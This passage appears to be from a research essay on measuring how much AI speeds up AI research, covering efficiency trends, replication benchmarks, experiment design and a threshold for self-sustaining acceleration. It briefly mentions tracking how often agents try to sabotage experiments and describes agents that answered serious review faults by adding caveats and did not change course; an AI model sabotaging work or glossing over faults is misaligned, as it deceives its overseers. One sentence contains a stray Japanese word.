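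Scores can also rise faster than usefulness if developers train models towards the tests, which would make all the benchmark-based estimates too high. Anson Ho thinks this effect is small, because some of the gains carry over to other work. He also offers a simpler comparison: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year.

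None of this shows that any single estimate is right. I put the most weight on "several-fold a year" because methods with different weaknesses agree on that much.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removing one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parts at a time brings the total gain to about 76-fold for 2012–2023, or 1.5-fold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues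 had found a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

Much of the gap may come from the size of the training runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a lenient accuracy target and 29-fold at a stricter one. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching from the LSTM to early transformers. Better rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, which also matter more in large runs, add a factor of 3.7. Smaller innovations bring the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues put the frontier figure at 2.5-fold, and Anson Ho gets 2.2-fold for a somewhat larger run.

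The extrapolation is long, from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10^17 operations to a 2023 run that used about 10^22. A small error in the slope would therefore change the total a great deal. The experiments also did not test better data or any post-training. Still, the basic finding makes any efficiency trend harder to interpret.

Gundlach and colleagues show why with a hypothetical series of models that share the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens as training runs get larger, but it stays at a constant factor of 2 when compared with an ordinary transformer. With the LSTM as the baseline, a company that increased its compute faster would seem to make faster algorithmic progress, and a company whose compute stopped growing would seem to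 slow down, even if its researchers were as productive as ever.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing and had no reason to look for others. If so, researchers (or AI systems) with a fixed supply of chips could look for methods that work at the scale those chips allow, and past dependence on scale would overstate how much a chip shortage would slow them down.

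### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues also built a method for detecting an acceleration. It fits two straight lines to the capabilities of frontier models, chooses the date where they meet, and reports an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. On the real data, the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 a year before then and 0.689 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below the threshold.

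Epoch AI later repeated the exercise on the ECI. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to December 2025, estimates that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the index rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year. The faster pace has therefore lasted, but the index shows no clear second break, even though the use of coding agents grew greatly in those two years.

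METR's time horizons suggest a similar speedup in 2024, when their doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, a factor of 1.75. This is weaker confirmation than independent data would give, because the two series cover many of the same models and capability on the common scale predicts time horizons well.

The date of the break is uncertain, and the break itself may not be real. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If there were a 20% prior chance of a real doubling, and the method always caught one, an alarm would be right with a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look further.

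The frontier had also just had a slow year. On their scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 1.60, and Claude 3 Opus, released a year later, scores 1.67. OpenAI's o1 reached 2.28 by the end of 2024. Lines fitted to a slow year and then a fast one will have different slopes even if nothing lasting has changed. Two more years of fast growth make chance an unlikely explanation for the whole break, but the slow year could easily have shifted its estimated date by several months.

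AI assistance can explain very little of this acceleration. The AI Futures Project's respondents put the progress multiplier at about 1.15 in late 2024. If algorithms supply a little over half of frontier progress, that multiplier would have raised the overall pace by about 8%, but the pace nearly doubled.

### What else could have caused it

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the obvious candidate to explain the faster growth. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move to reasoning was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. With k at 0.168, that is 0.39 on the capability scale, slightly more than the 0.34 a year by which growth sped up. So reasoning could by itself account for the first year of faster growth,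 but it would explain the following years only if developers kept finding similar gains. The fitted break also comes several months before the first reasoning models, although the slow year before the break may explain its early date.

Some of that gain came from using more compute for each answer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that models such as o1 and o3 use more compute when they run. Algorithmic efficiency measures count only training compute, so a model that runs ten times as long on each answer and scores higher appears to have better algorithms.

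In the data that Whitfill and colleagues collected, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same steady rate from 2018 to 2025. Their model, in which compute alone drives algorithmic progress, fits this history. But any two steady trends will fit each other, and staff numbers were also growing. Adding staff to the model changes its predictions only a little. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. If a model without AI labour can reproduce the trend, we cannot use the trend to measure how much AI labour contributed.

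Companies also spent more on data. Anson Ho reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments where models learn by trial and error. He finds better data a more plausible explanation for the past year's progress than larger training runs, because training compute did not grow much.

Finally, the benchmarks changed, and Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models gained most. They also cannot estimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks precisely, because few models do well on them. The weight of each benchmark can also be arbitrary, since splitting one test into two similar halves would double its influence. An index built from office work or long software projects might show a break of a different size or date.

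These causes overlap in time, and each would make the same trend line steeper. Public data on training compute would at least help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish it.

### How large a change would show up

Suppose that efficiency normally triples every year and that AI suddenly raises the progress multiplier from 1 to 1.5. After six months, efficiency would have grown by a factor of 3^0.75 = 2.28, compared with 3^0.5 = 1.73 without AI. It would therefore be 3^0.25 = 1.32 times its old trend. The table shows this ratio for other multipliers and periods.

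| Progress multiplier | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 1.32 | 1.73 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, a 1.5-fold speedup would make it only 1.32 times higher than expected after six months. That difference would be hard to detect, because an analyst who believes that efficiency normally triples each year and another who believes that it grows sixfold already disagree by a factor of 1.41 over the same period. Over a full year, the speedup would turn threefold growth into 5.2-fold growth, which is within the range of every estimate in the earlier table that has one.

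The effect on capability is also small. With k at 0.168, a factor of 1.32 raises capability by 0.046, which is about one month of normal frontier progress. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 of each other, so a single release from a different company could move the frontier by more than 0.046. On the ECI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so multiplying it by 1.32 adds less than two. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

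If an analyst uses one method for the whole period, its errors cancel out when comparing growth before and after a break, but only if those errors stay the same. Suppose the true value of k is 0.12 and the analyst uses 0.168. The analyst then attributes too much progress to compute, and this error shrinks when compute grows more slowly. If growth in training compute fell from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, the measured growth of algorithmic efficiency would rise by a factor of about 1.26, even if the algorithms were improving no faster. A real 1.2-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress, starting from threefold growth a year, would look almost identical.

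In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method detected a doubling in the rate of overall capability progress within two to three months when the scores were moderately noisy. Overall capability depends on compute as well as algorithms, so if algorithms supply 0.3 of the yearly 0.55, the progress multiplier would have to reach about 2.8 to double the total. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the change did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of models sped up, as might happen if one company gained from AI well before its competitors.

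### The wait between a better tool and a better score

Whitfill and colleagues treat new compute as if it immediately produced better models, but note that there must be some delay, if only for training. For a new research tool, there are more sources of delay.

If a company's staff got a much better coding agent in January, the first sign of it in benchmark trends would appear about fifteen months later. In this example, staff need until March to learn what the agent does well and reorganise their work around it. They then prepare experiments faster, but they still have to wait for the experiments to run and check that the results hold up in larger runs before using them. In September the company fixes the design of its next large model and leaves out anything that isn't ready. Training lasts until November, and further training and safety testing last until January. After release, outside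 groups need time to run their benchmarks, and the detection method needs two or three months of results.

I made up these dates, and a company can shorten the wait by improving an existing model through post-training, which needs no new pre-training run. But in this example, the first results would come from a model that benefited from only six months of faster research, from March to September. At a multiplier of 1.5, those six months give the factor of 1.32 from the table, and by the time anyone measures it, staff are using a much newer tool.

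Someone with access to unreleased models can avoid the last two steps, as METR did in its autumn study of Anthropic, but must still wait for experiments and training. That delay is one reason to treat a steady ECI as weak evidence about the multiplier today, though it is better evidence about the multiplier in 2025.

### How a steady trend can hide a rising multiplier

Even after any delay, faster research need not make the line steeper. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation from economics:

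growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ,

where A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. Their ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. If research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

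Epoch AI got its most reliable estimate of r from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers record the tests they run on proposed changes and the playing strength each change adds. Epoch AI used the tests to measure effort and converted the gains in strength into equivalent computing time. The estimate was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, effort has to grow 3.8-fold a year for efficiency to keep tripling annually. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but they were based on much less data. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, since both efficiency and research effort seem to have grown about threefold a year.

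Suppose r, λ and β are all 1, and growth in staff and chips slows so that, without AI, research effort only doubles each year instead of tripling. Efficiency would then rise 5.8-fold over two years instead of ninefold, and by the end it would be growing only 2.1-fold a year. Now suppose AI makes research effort 1.5 times as large after one year and 2.25 times as large after two. Total effort and efficiency would both still triple each year. Efficiency would follow a straight line on a log-scale chart, so Anthropic's check for faster improvement would detect no acceleration, even though the progress multiplier had risen from 1 to 2.25.

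Slower growth in training compute can hide the multiplier in the same way. If compute growth slowed from 4.5-fold to threefold a year, a multiplier of 1.37 on threefold algorithmic progress would exactly make up for the slowdown, and capability would stay on trend. Whitfill and colleagues' model, which uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, predicts a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. If horizons stayed on the old trend through such a slowdown, that would be a sign that something else, possibly AI, was speeding up research.

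The same equation also helps interpret a large rise in effort without a bend in the trend. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, yet the ECI has stayed close to its post-2024 pace. We can't tell from the index alone whether the extra agents are still a small part of total effort, their results haven't reached released models, or they have done little useful work.

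### Defining a threefold acceleration

Forecasters betting on an acceleration need to agree on what would count as one. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to define it in an August 2025 pilot study, included in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They measured progress by the growth in "effective compute" between an older model and a newer one. This is how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the methods available when the older one was made, with about three months to adapt those methods to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute and its methods needed half as much for the same result, effective compute rose fourfold.

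A threefold acceleration would count only if effective compute grew at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years before 2024.

This test is much harder to meet than Anthropic's twofold threshold because it includes training compute. If compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency used to triple each year, effective compute was growing 13.5-fold a year. Tripling that pace through algorithms alone would take a progress multiplier of about 5.7, or about 4.3 if efficiency had been growing tenfold a year. The time limit makes the test harder still, because an acceleration that began at the start of 2028 would have only one year to count, and progress that year would have to be five times as fast as normal.

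The definition is precise, but nobody could observe the quantity directly. No team will train a model with 2018 methods and a million times the compute to see whether it matches a modern one. If old methods gain less from scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, even the largest realistic amount of compute might not be enough. METR and its partner proposed that an imaginary panel of experts should judge when two models were equally good, using benchmarks and the models' economic value. That covers reasoning models better than a measure of text prediction would, but it relies on judgement instead of measurement. Some participants' written explanations suggested that they had understood the definition differently.

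The study is also small, with eight experts and ten superforecasters, and on several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate and post-training was the most likely part to speed up. The study's most useful result may be which evidence would change their minds. Neither group would change their forecasts much if AI beat people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks that take about a day, because many expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. But when asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%.

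## Timing the reproduction of known results

Benchmark trends show faster research only after it has produced better models, but timing the research itself avoids that wait. An experimenter picks a result that once took a team a known amount of time, has people or agents reach it again with current tools, and divides the old time by the new one. If the original team needed 40 days and a researcher with today's agents needs 4, the ratio is 10. The old time serves as an estimate of how long the work would take without today's AI, which is part of the progress multiplier but can't be observed. The ratio also reflects other advantages, because whoever repeats the work can use the first team's discoveries and has better software and chips. No published study appears to separate these advantages from the help AI gives, and most of the closest studies recorded how good a result was, not how long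 it took.

### Replicating published papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without using the original authors' code. An author of each paper helped write its marking scheme, and the 20 schemes contain 8,316 requirements, such as implementing a certain test or matching a certain finding. A language model did the marking and agreed with human markers about 83% of the time in a separate check.

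In Starace and colleagues' main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% on average and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. When they changed the prompts and stopped the agents from finishing early, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 16.1%. The scores therefore depend on the software around a model as well as on the model.

Eight people who held or were studying for PhDs in machine learning also attempted four of the papers. On three of them, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first but mostly stopped improving after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours.

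Those curves give a rough task speedup, but its size depends on the target score. The agent took about an hour to reach a score that took people about a day, a speedup of roughly 24. It never reached 41.4%, so it has no speedup for that target. If a person could take over the agent's draft after an hour and continue from the same score, reaching 41.4% would take about 25 hours in total instead of 48, a speedup of 1.9. That assumes the person could understand the draft instantly.

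The participants could use assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so even this comparison is not with work done without AI. Their recorded hours also include time when their machines ran experiments unattended, so a recorded day contained less than a day of human work.

These scores come from models that are now old. Agents have since mastered an easier kind of replication, in which they get the original code and must make it run. Anthropic reports that success on a benchmark of this kind rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. On the leaderboard for Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the organisers declared the benchmark solved after a user ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code instead of the organisers' own agent software, and after they had corrected some marking errors by hand. Part of the improvement therefore came from better software and marking, and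 neither the old score nor the new one measures how much time the agents would save a researcher.

### The NanoGPT speed-run

The NanoGPT speed-run is a public contest to write the program that trains a small language model fastest. The model must reach a loss (a measure of its errors in predicting text) of 3.28 on a fixed set of web pages, and every entrant uses eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because the target and hardware are fixed, faster times have to come from better software.

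The contest began in June 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By May 2025 the record was under 3 minutes, and *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of the same name later cut it from 96.8 seconds to 95.2. Training became at least 15 times faster in the first eleven months but less than twice as fast again in the next nine, although coding agents improved greatly during those nine. The easy ideas may have run out, or fewer people may have been competing. Because the contest has no record of how many hours entrants worked, its results don't show how long the research took.

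AI systems entered late and at first added little. Locus cut the record by 0.9%, Hiverge by 1.3% and Aster by 1.6%, the last by refining low-level code that runs on the chips. A large automated search by the company Prime Intellect in May 2026 did better, and the company reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

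*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the contest's past records. In each of 19 tasks, an agent starts from one record-holding program and tries to match the next record. Its score is the time it saves divided by the time the human record-setter saved. If the record fell from 300 seconds to 200 and the agent gets to 260, it scores 0.4.

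On some attempts the agents had to find the improvement themselves, and on others they received hints describing it. Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% when given an outline of the new code, and about 46% when also given a description and a short paper. Hints therefore at least doubled the score, but even when o3-mini knew the method, its code achieved less than half of the human speedup.

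Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an agent could repeat a series of discoveries by building on its own earlier programs. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second, and none of the third. Research also builds on earlier results, so a test that gives the agent a perfect starting point for every step is likely to overstate how fast it could repeat the whole series. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones might get further.

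OpenAI's July 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models reports a version of the speed-run on a single H100. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent removes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.5. The scoring scale makes later gains look small, because a solution twice as fast as the best human one would score 86%, only 14 points more.

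### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A commentary on Anthropic's post, *The Research Loop*, describes the task as a miniature version of research, in which Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and measures the code.

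The 52-fold figure measures how fast the finished code runs, not how much faster anyone did the work. Using it as researcher uplift in Greenblatt's rule would give a meaningless progress multiplier of almost 9. Calculating a task speedup requires knowing how long a person would need to reach 52-fold, but the human reference covers only a fourfold speedup.

The time a person would need to match the score depends on how the human reference is extended. A fourfold speedup takes two doublings, and a 52-fold speedup takes about 5.7. If every doubling takes a person the same amount of time, 52-fold would take about 11 to 23 hours. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, it would take 68 to 136 hours. A person might also never reach 52-fold. The same score could therefore represent a long day's work or more than three weeks of it. A task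 speedup would also have to count the time someone spent setting up the task and checking the code.

The measured speed-up depends as much on the starting code as on the model. If a person can make a program four times as fast in an afternoon, the program was very inefficient to begin with. The speed-run record had already been tuned many times when Aster improved it by 1.6%. Code for a company's large training runs is probably closer in efficiency to the speed-run record than to Anthropic's starting code, because engineers have strong reasons to tune it. The 52-fold figure still shows that Claude has become far better at optimising code against a clear measure. METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script came closer to measuring time saved.

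### Questions whose answers are not public

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer research questions whose answers had not been published. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personalities of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data has become unreliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and rented chips to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

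The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including fixing faulty chip servers and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised people involved in the project, as 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed before the runs had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests, and when other AI systems reviewed their work and found serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

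An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on a repeat of one question, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The evidence is limited to two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model. None of these limitations seems likely to turn a score of 1 or 2 into an acceptance, but they could affect the team's explanation of why the agents failed.

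The rejections show that the agents could not reach the result alone, so their time to reach it is undefined. A researcher working with those agents could still save a lot of time by handing them all the engineering.

Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at AI companies comes from improving well-defined measures step by step rather than from work on open-ended questions. If most of it comes from step-by-step improvement, the speed-run and Anthropic's task are better guides to the progress multiplier than the two rejected papers. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and not the choice of research ideas, so there is the least evidence about that choice.

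OpenAI has a test for which the answers are private and the時間 people needed are known. It consists of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The GPT-5.6 models fix more of them than earlier models did, but still only some. OpenAI reports how many bugs the models fix but not how long they take, so the test doesn't measure how quickly models reproduce known results. It also includes only bugs that people eventually solved.

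### Why a fast reproduction overstates AI's help

A researcher who knows that a method works can skip the search for it. Suppose a team tried eight ideas for a week each, and only the last one worked. Someone who has read the paper can reproduce the result in a week, eight times as fast, without using any AI. If the team had recorded only the successful week, the ratio would be 1. That would be a fair test of implementation, but it would leave out the seven weeks of search that a progress multiplier has to include.

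Knowing that an answer exists also helps, because it gives people a reason to keep trying when their first attempts fail. The original team didn't know this when deciding whether to give up. Experimenters also tend to choose results that turned out well and are easy to check, and AI may help more with those than with research in general.

The method may also be in the model's training data. The speed-run's organisers publish each record's code with a summary of the changes, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the models they tested may have been trained on some of it. For almost all the papers in PaperBench, the authors' code is online. Starace and colleagues gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs in which agents used forbidden material, but no such check can detect what a model memorised in training. They thought memorisation was unlikely to matter for the models of the time, because the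 papers were so recent. It matters more for current models, which may have been trained on the papers.

Developers can even train agents on the test itself. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents on the NanoGPT speed-run, rewarding them according to how well and how quickly their code trained the model. An agent trained this way may get much better at the speed-run without getting better at most other research. Cunningham and colleagues call this an improvement in "narrow" capabilities. They discuss the possibility that AI gets rapidly better at optimising for some measures but not at finding every kind of algorithmic improvement. The kinds it finds more slowly would then limit progress.

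Better libraries and hardware also save time whether or not anyone uses AI. Zhao and colleagues left out one speed-run record because the whole gain came from a new version of PyTorch, the software library that the programs use. They also reran the human records on their own machines so that differences between computers would not affect the scores. Original results can also become standard tools. Entrants in the speed-run invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, which Moonshot AI later used to train Kimi K2. Anyone who repeats the contest today can use Muon from the start.

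Other errors have the opposite effect. A person replicating a paper lacks the original team's experience and needs time to understand the work, which may be why the people in PaperBench started slowly. A poor setup can also make an agent look worse than it is. These errors are probably smaller than the error from already knowing the answer, at least when the original search was long.

### A design with four arms

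An experiment could separate AI's help from inherited knowledge by randomly assigning researchers to four groups. Two groups would use AI and two would not. Within each pair, one group would see how the original team got its result, and the other would see only the research question. Everyone would have the same chips and current software libraries.

The table gives invented average times for a result that originally took 40 days.

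| | Method withheld | Method known | Speedup from knowing the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 days | 10 days | 3 |
| With AI | 20 days | 4 days | 5 |
| **Task speedup from AI** | **1.5** | **2.5** | |

A simple reproduction study would compare the original 40 days with the 4 days of the group that had both AI and the method, and report a tenfold speedup. The four groups show where that figure comes from:

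40/4 = (40/30) × (30/10) × (10/4) = 1.33 × 3 × 2.5.

Better libraries and hardware account for a speedup of 1.33 times, knowing the method for 3 times, and AI for 2.5 times. The speedup from AI is only 1.5 times when the researcher doesn't already know what to do, and that is the figure that matters for new research.

The meaning of the 1.5 depends on what the experimenter times. If it covers only researchers' working hours, it estimates researcher uplift on such projects, and raising it to Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 gives a progress multiplier of 1.25. If it covers the whole project, including waiting for experiments on the same number of chips, it is already close to a progress multiplier for that project and needs no exponent. Treating the tenfold figure as uplift would give a multiplier of 3.5.

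The method has to be new to the model as well as to the participants. If the original paper was in the AI's training data, the group given AI but not the method could finish in close to 4 days instead of 20. The apparent speedup on unknown problems would then approach 30/4, or 7.5. Using unpublished papers, as Kirgis and colleagues did, avoids this if the experiment finishes before the papers are released. The papers' authors could also log their hours as they work, including time spent on failed attempts, which would be more reliable than reconstructing the hours later.

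Some participants will never reach the result, and leaving them out would distort the averages. If 4 of 10 people with AI finished in 5 days and the other 6 were still working after 30, the average among those who finished would be 5 days. A better method would be to set a time limit and compare the share of each group that had finished by each day. Each person could attempt a given result only once, because afterwards they would know the answer. As in METR's second trial, people who rely on AI may also refuse to work without it.

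The main obstacle is the amount of work required. Suppose completion times vary between people and projects with a standard deviation of 0.8 on a natural-log scale. Each of the four groups would then need about 61 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speedup at the usual 5% significance level. With the average times in the table, the 244 attempts would take about 3,900 working days, or 17 years of one person's work. Easier tasks would take less time, but a task that fits into a day leaves little room for the search that the experiment is meant to measure. Chan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons of people and AI on research tasks, but note that these take significantly more effort than benchmarks or staff surveys.

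No one appears to have run all four arms. Zhao and colleagues tested agents with and without the method but no people. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the method but tested only agents and timed no human work. The people in PaperBench knew the method and could all use AI. METR's trials compared work with and without AI, but on ordinary software tasks.

A cheaper first step would be to repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues and give half of the agents the original authors' central idea. If those agents wrote acceptable papers, that would mean agents lack the ability to find and pursue the right idea. If they failed too, that would mean agents also struggle to turn a good idea into convincing evidence. Each run would cost thousands of dollars rather than take months of a researcher's time, but the experiment wouldn't measure how much faster a person works with AI.

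## Two proposals for better data from AI companies

Nearly every estimate of the progress multiplier uses at least one number that outsiders have had to guess, such as the labour exponent or the share of the week that researchers used to spend on coding. AI companies could measure many of these numbers, and two papers from 2026 list what the companies should collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automated research. Cunningham and colleagues (2026, version dated September) used existing data to estimate how close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration, then listed the data that would most improve the estimate. They concluded that AI is still below that point, but their inputs are uncertain enough that they could be wrong. No company appears to have adopted either list in full.

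### Metrics that companies could collect now

Seven of the metrics relate to the pace of research. Six others concern how well people oversee AI (for example, how often agents try to sabotage experiments), and the last is AI's performance on research benchmarks. Chan and colleagues rated how feasible each metric is and how commercially sensitive the results would be.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | One limitation |
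|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | People's skills vary, so results are hard to compare over time |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Does not show what caused a gain |
| Staff estimates of AI's help | High | Low | Subjective |
| Researchers' time, logged by software | Moderate | Low to moderate | Also changes with company priorities |
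| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring also depends on funding |
| Compute by type of use | Moderate to high | High | Companies may define the categories differently |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Also rises with chip prices or waste |

Only the comparison of teams can include people working without AI, so it comes closest to measuring the missing half of the multiplier. The gap between people alone and mixed teams is a task speedup, while the gap between mixed teams and AI alone shows whether people still add anything. Testing AI alone costs very little where a human baseline already exists. Comparing people alone with mixed teams matters most here, but it is expensive because it needs skilled people who will work without AI, and METR found them hard to recruit.

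Chan and colleagues suggest that the staff survey ask separately about each kind of work, such as debugging or designing experiments. METR (2026) thought the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Asking about each kind of work would address the second problem.

Separate answers are more useful alongside the time logs, because the effect of speeding up one kind of work depends on how much time that work takes. If researchers now spend 20% of their time on coding and AI makes coding five times faster, this week's work would have taken 1.8 weeks without AI, which is a measure of speed uplift rather than value uplift. Logs that start now can't show how researchers divided their week before AI, and Kwa's estimate of Anthropic's uplift depends most on that division.

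Headcount is harder to interpret. A company that automates research might need fewer people, but until automation is complete, AI can also make each person more valuable, so the company might hire more.

Chan and colleagues warn that progress may not change in proportion to the metrics. If one human task holds up research, automating everything else changes the metrics a lot but barely speeds up research. In the formula for a fixed workload, raising AI's share of the work from 50% to 60% raises the limit on speedup from 2 to 2.5, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20. Most of the metrics also lag, since they record automation that has already happened.

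### Why the next model's gain matters more than the total

Total uplift is the gain from all AI so far, compared with having no AI. Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much the next improvement will add. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want to know how much research effort rises with one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Suppose two companies have both reached a fourfold uplift, one while its models gained 40 points (about 3.5% a point) and the other over its models' last 8 points (about 17% a point). A survey of total uplift would find no difference between them, but another point would speed up research about five times as much at the second company as at the first.

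The gain from one model to the next is also easier to measure. In METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script, the newer of two models gave a speedup of 1.8 over the older one. The models were released four months apart, and at its usual pace the index would rise about five points in that time, so the gain is about 12% per point. But this is for one coding task, and a company's research as a whole would speed up by less.

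### Where the 15% threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop with three links. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if

return to research × capability gain from better algorithms × research gain from capability > 1.

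The return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, is about 1. For the second link they use 6.5, meaning that the index rises 6.5 points when efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural-log scale). They have almost no evidence on the third link, so they solve for the value it would need, 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

The same number follows from a typical year, in which research effort and efficiency both triple and better algorithms add 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 points to the index. If staff and chips stopped growing, those 7.1 points would have to triple research effort by themselves, so each point would have to raise the natural log of research effort by ln 3 / 7.1 = 0.154. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its research about 15% more productive.

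Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI gave no uplift then and gives a fourfold uplift now, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey. The gain is therefore about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is 1.09. They think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true gain should be even further below the threshold.

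### How uncertain the inputs are

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Gain estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Better algorithms add 3.7 points, not 6.5 | 27% | 9% |
| True uplift is 2, not 4 | 15% | 4% |
| Fourfold uplift, with a labour exponent of 0.55 | 15% | 5% |
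| Uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months | 15% | 13% |

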